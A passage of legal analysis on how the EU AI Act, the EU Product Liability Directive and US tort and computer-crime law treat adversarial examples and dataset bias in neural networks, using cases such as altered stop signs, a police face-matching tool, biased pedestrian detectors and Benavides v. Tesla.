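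Suppose a camera system at a road tunnel detects the orange warning plates on lorries carrying dangerous goods and closes a barrier. The system would probably be high-risk under Annex III, as a safety component in the management of road traffic. A driver puts a football sticker on a plate without thinking about the cameras, and the barrier stays open. Paragraph 4 covers this error, because the sticker is an irregularity in the system's environment and nobody was trying to change its output. Paragraph 5 would apply if the driver had printed a pattern computed to defeat the network. A driver who covered the plate to deceive human inspectors would be a borderline case, but paragraph 4 seems the better fit because that driver did not intend to exploit a vulnerability in the system.

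The provider can't know why someone will put a sticker on a plate, so it has to prepare for both accidents and attacks. For paragraph 4, it could photograph plates with ordinary stickers, dirt and damage and measure how often the system errs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests stress tests, checks for changes in the incoming data and deliberately introduced faults to verify resilience. For paragraph 5, the provider has to search for the sticker that would cause the most errors. A system can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, just as networks that tolerate random noise can fail against adversarial examples.

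The two paragraphs also allow different ways of showing compliance. Under recital 77, as summarised in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a system that also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements. The recital does not extend this option to robustness against accidents.

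### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

One of the questions for providers in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* is what numerical threshold would count as appropriate robustness. The Act does not set one. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. A single figure for all systems would make little sense, because robust accuracy depends on the threat model.

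Tamponi and colleagues suggest specifying which aspect of performance must remain stable and under which changes. They compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One study tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested how well it detected signs of tuberculosis in American images. Both studies measured robustness, but neither result would show how the network performs in the other kind of test.

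"As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate", and Nolte and colleagues discuss the tension between the two. The more plausible reading is that a provider must adopt every measure that improves resilience without an unreasonable loss elsewhere. A literal reading would require the most resilient design available, even if it made many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. That is hard to reconcile with Article 15, which also requires appropriate accuracy, and Article 9, which requires a balance between the requirements. On the more plausible reading, a provider that left out a cheap fail-safe would find it hard to defend the decision, but one that rejected adversarial training because of a measured loss of accuracy could have a good case.

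A literal reading would also be odd, because it would require the greatest possible resilience to accidents but only appropriate technical solutions against attacks. It seems unlikely that the legislators meant to give attacks less attention.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to turn these general terms into specific tests. Companies do not have to use them, but authorities presume that a system meeting such a standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and placed a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

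The first reference appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It was for a quality management standard, which covers a company's procedures and does not establish that any particular network is robust. The table shows the status of the most relevant documents, based on Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg government list, and the catalogues of Serbia's standards institute (ISS) and iTeh Standards (*prEN 18282*).

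| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, with a reference in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft; comment period closed in January 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; open to formal comment from May 2026, with publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the standards, described an exceptional measure to speed up the work. If a draft receives a positive response at the comment stage, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. Known weaknesses may therefore remain in the version that companies first use. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa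 Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in the process.

Finished standards may still be too general. Tamponi and colleagues found that the existing technical report on the robustness of neural networks only gives an overview of assessment methods, and that the planned standards are mostly meant to cover every sector. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of good practices that providers can help keep current. Such a collection would be easier to update for new attacks than a printed standard. But providers have an interest in recommending tests that their products pass, so someone independent would need to check their contributions.

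### A face-matching tool under the rules

Suppose a company sells police forces a tool that compares stills from security cameras with a gallery of custody photographs. When the person is in the gallery, the tool finds them in 97% of test searches. In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, it returns 39 false matches (0.39%). The false match rate is 0.1% for white people (9 in 9,000 searches) and 3% for Black people (30 in 1,000). If people in the gallery wear glasses printed with a pattern computed to defeat the tool, it finds only 15% of them.

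The tool is high-risk because it identifies people remotely by comparing their faces with a database. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches one document would not be in this category. The original Act requires an outside assessment of the tool unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications approved by the Commission. For police systems, a public supervisory authority carries out the assessment. Without a finished standard on accuracy and robustness, the provider can't certify the tool itself instead.

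The provider must show that its data reflect police work, including dark or blurred stills and faces seen from above. It must also show that it looked for differences between groups, and explain what it did about a false-match rate 30 times as high for Black people. That ratio does not automatically breach the Act, but a provider that never calculated it would have failed to examine its data and results properly, and one that knew about it and did nothing would need a strong justification. Because these rates depend on the match threshold, the provider should be able to show results at several thresholds. If it used data on ethnicity to make the comparison, it must also show that it met the conditions in Article 4a.

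The provider's risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse. Police may upload unsuitable pictures or prefer settings that produce more potential suspects, as happened in the UK. The provider might make the tool reject poor images or prevent users from lowering the threshold too far.

For the patterned glasses, the provider must show that it considered adversarial examples, tested the tool against an attacker who knew how it worked, and took suitable measures. Under Article 15, these measures may include detecting and responding to attacks, so the network itself need not withstand every one. Human review is a poor defence against the glasses. Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt the police. This check can catch some false matches, but when the glasses cause the tool to miss someone,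 there is no match to review. Software that detects unusual patterns on a face and requests another picture would address the problem more directly.

Article 13 requires the provider to give police forces instructions that state the tool's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could reduce them. The instructions must include performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and a provider would struggle to justify omitting a thirtyfold difference between groups. Reporting only the 97% and the 0.39% would therefore be inadequate. The provider should also give the threshold and gallery size for each figure, the false-match rate for each group, and the 15% result with a description of the attack.

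The authority would find it easier to prove that the provider had failed to test, examine or disclose something than to prove that 3% or 15% was an unacceptable result. Logs and incident reports may later provide evidence of how the tool performs in use. Whether a breach of the Act also makes a product defective is a separate question.

### The United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of these duties. Tamponi and colleagues mention that NIST has developed a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework, published in 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers harmful bias, security and resilience, and recommends testing and documentation, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

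Some sectors have binding rules. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to companies seeking US federal permission to sell a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet. The company must submit a plan for finding and dealing with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The section would normally cover a connected chest X-ray classifier. It does not mention adversarial examples, so the company and the regulator have to work out whether altered images count as a threat to the device.

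The device rule does not apply to the face-matching tool. A US police force that wants the tool's error rates for different groups may find them in NIST's published tests, if the vendor chose to submit the algorithm. Otherwise, the force has to ask for them in the purchase contract, unless state law requires the vendor to allow independent testing.

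## When a biased or vulnerable system is a defective product

An injured person can often get compensation without proving that a developer broke the AI Act or was careless. In the EU and most of the United States, it can be enough to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The EU and US tests for a defect differ, and courts have not yet settled how either applies to adversarial examples or dataset bias.

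### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 law it replaces, but the new definition expressly includes software. According to the preamble, reproduced in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a carmaker that builds such software into a car is liable for defects in the software.

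The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant can't use it against the maker of biased recruitment software. A child injured by a car with a biased pedestrian detector can use it because the harm is physical.

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first enter commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected the date from 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A car sold earlier stays under the old law even if it crashes in 2030. However, the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change is a software update, so a large enough update might bring an older car under the new rules.

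Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. Claimants generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so courts in a country that misses the deadline will have to apply the old national law, reading it in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

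The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence claims involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for claims against deployers. A hospital that only uses a defective X-ray classifier is not its manufacturer, so a patient who wants compensation from the hospital must usually prove fault under national law.

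### How the Directive defines a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not those of the victim or of engineers who know how often networks fail. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several factors the Directive lists are relevant to neural networks.

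Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements are among them, and according to the preamble, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. Susceptibility to adversarial examples could qualify as such a vulnerability, since the AI Act covers these attacks in its cybersecurity rules. Another factor is the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside the one in question. If a company knows that hospitals will connect its X-ray classifier to several types of scanner, a court can consider how badly the classifier performs on each.

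Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. This would probably apply to automatic emergency brakes.

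A breach of the AI Act can help the claimant, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, and breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect. This helps only to a limited extent while the Act's main standard is an "appropriate" level of robustness. It helps even less against carmakers, because most of the Act does not apply directly to road vehicles.

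A product is not defective solely because a better product or a later update exists. A provider can therefore release a more robust network without conceding that the old one was unsafe.

The manufacturer has several defences, but must prove any it relies on. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence does not apply if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. If researchers publish a new attack on a car's sign classifier two years after the sale, and the carmaker could have corrected the weakness remotely, it can't escape liability by arguing that the car was safe when it went on sale.

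### Design defects in the United States

US product liability is mainly state law, and states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk and show that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

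The choice of test can decide a case. Jurors know that a car should not drive through a stop sign in clear weather, but they have no everyday expectations about how a network should respond to stickers computed to fool it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that ordinary experience can resolve. In other cases, California uses the risk-utility test, and once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and does not require claimants to show an alternative design, though they may.

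A claimant can also sue in negligence, which concerns the company's conduct. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a second sensor costs $50 per car and would prevent one death for every 100,000 cars. Preventing each death would cost $5 million, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million in its own decisions. A jury does not have to follow such figures, but it could reasonably find that leaving out the sensor was careless.

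US courts have not agreed whether software is a product. The question hardly arises for a network inside a car, because the car is clearly a product. For software sold separately, the answer may depend on what it does and which part of it the claimant criticises. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and nobody distributed it commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

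A chest X-ray classifier falls between these cases. Its output is information, but the classifier is a commercial product whose technical design can be faulty. If it has the most demanding form of federal approval for medical devices, federal law blocks many state claims about its design. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding route, which leaves more room for such claims.

### Does a known weakness make a product defective?

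An argument for liability might run as follows:

1. The developer knew, or should have known, about the weakness.
2. The weakness caused harm of a foreseeable kind.
3. A safer option was available.
4. The product was therefore defective.

It is easy to show that both kinds of failure were known. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, and the AI Act mentions them by name. Researchers had also documented dataset bias long before most current products went on sale. A developer may not know how its own network performs for a particular group, but it will struggle to rely on that ignorance in a negligence claim if a simple test would have revealed the problem. Under the EU Directive, the claimant doesn't need to prove knowledge. The state of knowledge matters mainly when the manufacturer tries to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

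The claim about harm is stronger for dataset bias than for adversarial vulnerability. A widely sold car will encounter children, and a widely used X-ray classifier will receive images from unfamiliar scanners, so the resulting errors are close to certain. An adversarial accident happens only if someone attacks the system and the attack works. Only 2 of 30 published combinations of attack and function worked on production cars, so a manufacturer could argue that the risk was too small to require an expensive precaution. That argument is weaker if the manufacturer's own tests found an attack that worked reliably, or if the system gives people a motive to cheat, as a face-matching tool does for a wanted person.

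Whether a safer design existed depends on which alternative the claimant proposes. After an accident caused by an adversarial input, the obvious alternative is an adversarially trained network, which may be less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. A sign classifier with a similar loss would make about 85,000 more errors per million unaltered signs, and a jury could reasonably conclude that it was more dangerous overall. The claimant would do better to propose a change to the whole system, such as checking the network's answer against a map.

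For dataset bias, the claimant can propose more varied training data, a different decision threshold or one of the training methods that protect small groups. None of these is certain to help. Group DRO, for example, raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others. An expert would therefore need to test the proposal on the product or a very similar one.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three claims are true. Small cars are not defective merely because they protect their occupants less well than large ones, even though carmakers know this, people foreseeably die as a result, and large cars are available. The argument also needs a comparison between the risk and the expense, or the loss of accuracy or usefulness, that reducing it would have involved. That comparison is the core of the risk-utility test. In the EU, it can matter only to the extent that it affects the safety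 people are entitled to expect.

### If no design removes adversarial vulnerability

Under the Restatement, a claimant has to prove that another design would have reduced the risk, even if it would not have eliminated it. The relevant design is that of the whole product, not just the image classifier. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that no safer design existed merely by arguing that every accurate image classifier has adversarial examples.

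Redundancy is often the best alternative design. If a car also checks a map of stop signs, a sticker attack is much harder to carry out, though an attacker can still look for a sign that the map omits. A carmaker that already had such a map in the car but didn't use it this way would need a good explanation.

The manufacturer could also restrict where the product works. A driver-assistance system that switches on only on motorways never has to respond to a stop sign, and a classifier can reject images from scanners it hasn't been tested on. Such restrictions work even when researchers do not understand the underlying weakness. They make the product less useful, so whether they are reasonable depends on how much of its value comes from the excluded uses.

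A warning is a weaker answer to a defect than a safer design. Under the Directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer should likewise adopt a reasonable safer design rather than a warning that leaves a significant risk. A warning protects only people who receive it and can act on it. A radiologist who reads that a classifier is unreliable on images from a certain scanner can examine those images more carefully, but a pedestrian doesn't see a warning in a car's manual. Telling drivers to pay attention at all times also has limited value if the car makes it easy for them not to.

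If none of these measures is enough, the only option left is to not sell the product for that use. In a 2009 case about side airbags that had inflated when a car hit potholes, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that if a manufacturer can't design out a danger, whether it may sell the product at all depends on the size and likelihood of the risk and on the product's benefits. US courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole type of product, although the Restatement allows for designs so dangerous and of so little use that a claimant need not prove a safer alternative.

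Whether a product is defective therefore depends partly on what it would replace. Suppose a chemical plant installs a gate that opens whenever a camera recognises an employee's face. If printed glasses can defeat it and an ordinary key card would do the job just as well, selling the gate for that purpose is hard to justify. A classifier that gives radiologists a second opinion is easier to justify, because few people have a reason to attack it and withdrawing it could mean more missed tumours.

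### Can a manufacturer plead the state of knowledge?

Article 11 of the Directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the old law in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95) in 1997. The Commission had complained that British law made the defence too generous by asking what a producer of similar goods might be expected to have discovered. The Court dismissed the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the wording wrongly. But it held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew. The knowledge must also have been accessible when the product went on the market.

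Much of the research on both failures is free to read online, so accessibility is not a problem. It is less clear whether the defence covers a well-known weakness that nobody can fully remove, but its wording suggests that it does not, because it refers to discovering a defect rather than curing it.

Two decisions under the old law support this reading. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood was infected but, for part of the period, had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court in London rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 1995 in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny flaw. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that knows some sticker patterns will fool its network can't rely on the defence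 merely because it had not found the pattern that caused a crash.

The defence could still apply to a new kind of weakness that no accessible research had revealed. But the new Directive also refers to knowledge available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A carmaker that can update its cars remotely may therefore lose the defence when someone publishes the weakness, even if nobody could have discovered it at the time of sale. The wording is not entirely clear, because it joins the time of sale and the period of control with "or". One recital in the preamble mentions only the period of control, but another repeats the "or".

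Whether a manufacturer can use the defence also depends on national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that keep it in their laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it, so a manufacturer there would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

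A manufacturer that loses the defence can still win the case, because the claimant must show that the product was defective. In the blood case, the judge refused to consider whether the risk had been avoidable, even when deciding whether the blood was defective. Other High Court judges disagreed in two hip implant cases, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), and held that the practicality of a safer design could be relevant. The new Directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances and does not mention avoidability. A manufacturer can therefore best use the research on unsolved vulnerability to argue that the public was not entitled to expect complete resistance to attack.

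### A pedestrian detector that misses children

The case for a defect is easier to make when there is no attacker. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four image datasets. The detectors missed children at significantly higher rates than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The average difference was 20.14%, which appears to mean percentage points. Children tended to appear smaller in the images than adults, and the pedestrians the detectors missed also tended to appear small. Part of the gap may therefore come from children's size in the images rather than a shortage of children in the training data.

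Suppose a company uses such a detector in a self-driving car, and the detector can recognise people only once they reach a certain height in the image. If it recognises an adult 1.76 metres tall from 40 metres away, it will recognise a child 1.10 metres tall only from 25 metres. The table assumes that the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second.

| Speed of the car | Distance needed to stop | Adult, recognised at 40 m | Child, recognised at 25 m |
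|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 19 m | Car stops in time | Car stops in time |
| 60 km/h | 26 m | Car stops in time | Car hits the child at 12 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 33 m | Car stops in time | Car hits the child at 42 km/h |

Under the Directive, a child injured at 70 km/h would have a strong claim. The public is entitled to expect a self-driving car to protect children as well as adults, and children near roads are foreseeable. The court would not have to decide whether the gap came from the training data or from children's size, because a defect is a lack of safety, whatever its technical cause. The company could reply that no detector is perfect and that human drivers also hit children. That might defeat a claim based on one unavoidable miss, but it is a weak defence against a claim based on a pattern of misses that the company could have measured and allowed for.

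In a US state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the cause of the gap matters because it determines which alternative the claimant can propose. If the training data contained too few pictures of children, adding more would help. If the children are too small in the image, the claimant would need to propose a sharper camera or another kind of sensor. In this example, the car would also stop in time, with no change to the network, if it drove at no more than 50 km/h wherever children were likely to step into the road.

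The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented the accident. Suppose a system misses 30% of children and 10% of adults on comparable approaches. Lowering the children's rate to the adults' rate would prevent two of every three misses, so the improvement would more likely than not have saved a particular child. With rates of 50% and 30%, the gap is still 20 points, but the improvement would prevent only two of every five misses. A claimant in that position should argue that a 30% miss rate is itself unacceptable, not just that children fared worse than adults.

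*Bias Behind the Wheel* is strong evidence of a general problem but doesn't prove that any particular car is defective. The eight detectors it tested were not complete driving systems, which can combine many images with readings from other sensors. A claimant would need test results for the system in the car. Still, the study would make it hard for the company to justify not having run such tests. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children, so a company selling a car in December 2026 could not plausibly call the weakness undiscoverable.

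### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury can find a product defective even when the driver also made a serious mistake, as in the best-known US verdict on driver assistance. In that case, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida in April 2019 with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report on the appeal, the car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

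The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, had not done enough to keep them attentive and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and it also owed $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, McGee's mistake would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims if the car was defective.

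The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from about $243 million to about $172 million. The appeal appears to be still pending as of early December 2026.

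The verdict supports the idea that a safe design can include restricting where a system works or monitoring its driver better. The jury did not decide whether adversarial vulnerability is a defect. Nobody had altered the stop sign, and Tesla did not introduce automatic stopping for stop signs until 2020, so the case was not about a network misreading a sign that the car was supposed to stop for. The jury also did not have to decide whether Tesla's training data was biased or whether the system performed worse for some groups of people.

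A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, though a ruling on the appeal could carry more weight. IT之家 reports that Tesla has settled several other cases before trial, including one in June 2026 about a pedestrian's death and one in September about a car that hit a fire engine. Settlements leave courts with few opportunities to rule on what makes a driving system's design defective.

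## Who is liable when someone causes the error deliberately

Someone might stick a printed pattern on a stop sign, computed to make image classifiers err. Passers-by can still read the sign, but a car's driving system misclassifies it as a speed-limit sign, and the car drives through the junction and seriously injures a cyclist. The tests on production cars suggest that such an attack would rarely work. If it did, the cyclist might claim compensation from the person who altered the sign, the car's manufacturer, the vehicle's operator or the authority responsible for the road.

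### The person who altered the sign

The attacker's liability is the easiest to establish, and it doesn't depend on how neural networks work. Anyone who deliberately creates a danger on a road is liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for the injuries that predictably follow. The cyclist's difficulty is finding the attacker and then collecting compensation, since liability insurance usually excludes deliberate harm.

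Tampering with a sign is also a crime in itself. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for many US states' traffic laws, prohibits altering or defacing an official sign without lawful authority. If someone dies, the charge can be more serious. In 1997, a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter after three teenagers died at a junction with a missing stop sign, though an appeals court later overturned the convictions.

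In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere intentionally with a traffic sign if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A sticker that leaves the sign readable might not look dangerous, but the court must also consider what the accused knew. An attacker who had tested the sticker's pattern on a car's software therefore couldn't rely on its harmless appearance.

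### Is deceiving a car a computer crime?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). One of its offences, in section 1030(a)(2), covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. It doesn't fit the attacker, who obtains no information from the car. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) is a better candidate because it covers damage and doesn't require the offender to enter the computer. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, lists what prosecutors must prove:

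1. The defendant knowingly sent a program, information, code or a command to a computer, or caused this to happen.
2. By doing so, the defendant intentionally and without authorisation impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.
3. The computer was of a protected kind, such as one used in interstate commerce or communication.

A car's computer would probably meet the third condition, which courts interpret very broadly. The first two are harder.

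*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov et al., 2018) discusses a similar hypothetical case, in which the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant and someone is hurt. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign also transmits "information" to the car. Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had jammed a city's emergency radio system with radio signals.

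The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure, and that a small change to a physical object does not count as a transmission under the Act. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out, and the court refused to treat this as hacking. That case concerned access rather than damage, so it is a weaker guide to the stop sign case.

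Calo and colleagues consider the two sides about equally strong. They also worry that a rule broad enough to convict the founder might cover someone who wears make-up to avoid face recognition.

Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, are more willing to apply the Act. They suggest that stickers on a stop sign are a form of transmitted code that damages the car. In a similar example about an altered cheque, they count the bank's financial loss as the damage. This argument is weak because the Act defines damage as impairment of data or systems, not the losses that follow.

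Two years later, a team with the same lead author reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue that altered inputs are unlikely to breach either provision, because such inputs only trick the system into a wrong answer. But they assume a customer who sends altered images to an online service, not a stranger who misleads someone else's car. Their distinction is also hard to defend, because they think that queries which make an image classifier count squares do impair its integrity, even though those queries also leave the model's weights unchanged.

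In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the access offence. A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a number plate in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether a person may enter a system or a particular area within it (whether the "gates" are up or down). It left open whether only technical barriers can restrict entry or whether contracts and policies can too.

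The stop-sign case depends on the damage offence, so the ruling doesn't decide it. But the Court also remarked that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. That helps the attacker, since the car's files and software are unchanged. A prosecutor could answer that the car's internal record of the junction now contains a false speed limit, which impairs the integrity of its information. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour and other offences already cover the conduct. Because a broken leg is not a technological harm, the Court's remark also makes the Act a poor basis for the cyclist's own claim.

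No well-known court judgment appears to address a case in which an altered road sign misled a car. Calo and colleagues rely on hypothetical cases and analogies, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's application to adversarial attacks as an open question.

### The British and EU offences

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is easier to apply to the sign. Section 3 covers any unauthorised act in relation to a computer if the offender knows it is unauthorised and intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, the computer's operation or the reliability of its data. Prosecutors don't have to prove a transmission or actual damage, and the word "reliability" fits a misread sign well.

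*DPP v Lennon* (2006), decided under an earlier version of the offence, suggests that an attacker could not claim the owner's consent just because a car's camera is there to look at signs. A teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails, and the High Court held that a company does not, by accepting email, consent to email sent to disrupt its system. It is less certain that sticking paper to a metal sign is an act "in relation to" a computer.

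EU law is a worse fit. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish people who seriously hinder or interrupt an information system by methods such as inputting or transmitting data. A sticker becomes data only when the camera records it, and a car that keeps driving, but incorrectly, has not obviously stopped functioning. The Directive's offence of illegal access requires the offender to infringe a security measure, which the attacker did not do. National laws can go further than the Directive.

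### The manufacturer in US law

The cyclist has more reason to sue the manufacturer than the attacker because the manufacturer can pay. The cyclist must first show that the car was defective or that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer will argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it ends the manufacturer's responsibility for the harm.

A third party's deliberate crime doesn't automatically free the manufacturer from liability. Courts mainly ask whether someone in the manufacturer's position should have foreseen the crime. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier summary of US law, a third party's act doesn't shield a defendant from liability if the likelihood of such an act is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, if a carmaker should have checked road signs against a map because people tamper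 with signs, it can't use the tampering as an excuse.

Courts have reached different results in terrorism cases. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the Oklahoma City bombers' crime broke the chain of causation between the attack and the company that made the fertiliser in their bomb. In 2003, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had designed cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Hijacking was a known danger, and the doors were partly meant to keep intruders out. The stop sign case more closely resembles the Boeing case, because a driving system is supposed to deal with the signs it meets.

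The outcome depends largely on how broadly the court describes the event. Graffiti and stickers on road signs are common, so the cyclist should argue that the carmaker had to foresee a defaced sign. The carmaker would rather describe the event as an unprecedented attack using a pattern computed to fool its software. Courts generally require a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not every detail of how it happened, which favours the cyclist.

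In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a negligence claim over a consumer drone that crashes because of adversarial inputs. The court would also have no established industry practice against which to judge the manufacturer. The manufacturer may have adapted a model that academic researchers had shared online, which would make it harder to decide whose mistake it was.

A cyclist who wins may still not collect the full damages. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury assigns 80% of the responsibility to an attacker who has no money and 20% to the manufacturer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the manufacturer owes $200,000. Some states instead make a defendant that failed to guard against a deliberate wrong pay the wrongdoer's share as well, so the manufacturer would owe the full $1 million.

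### The manufacturer in EU law

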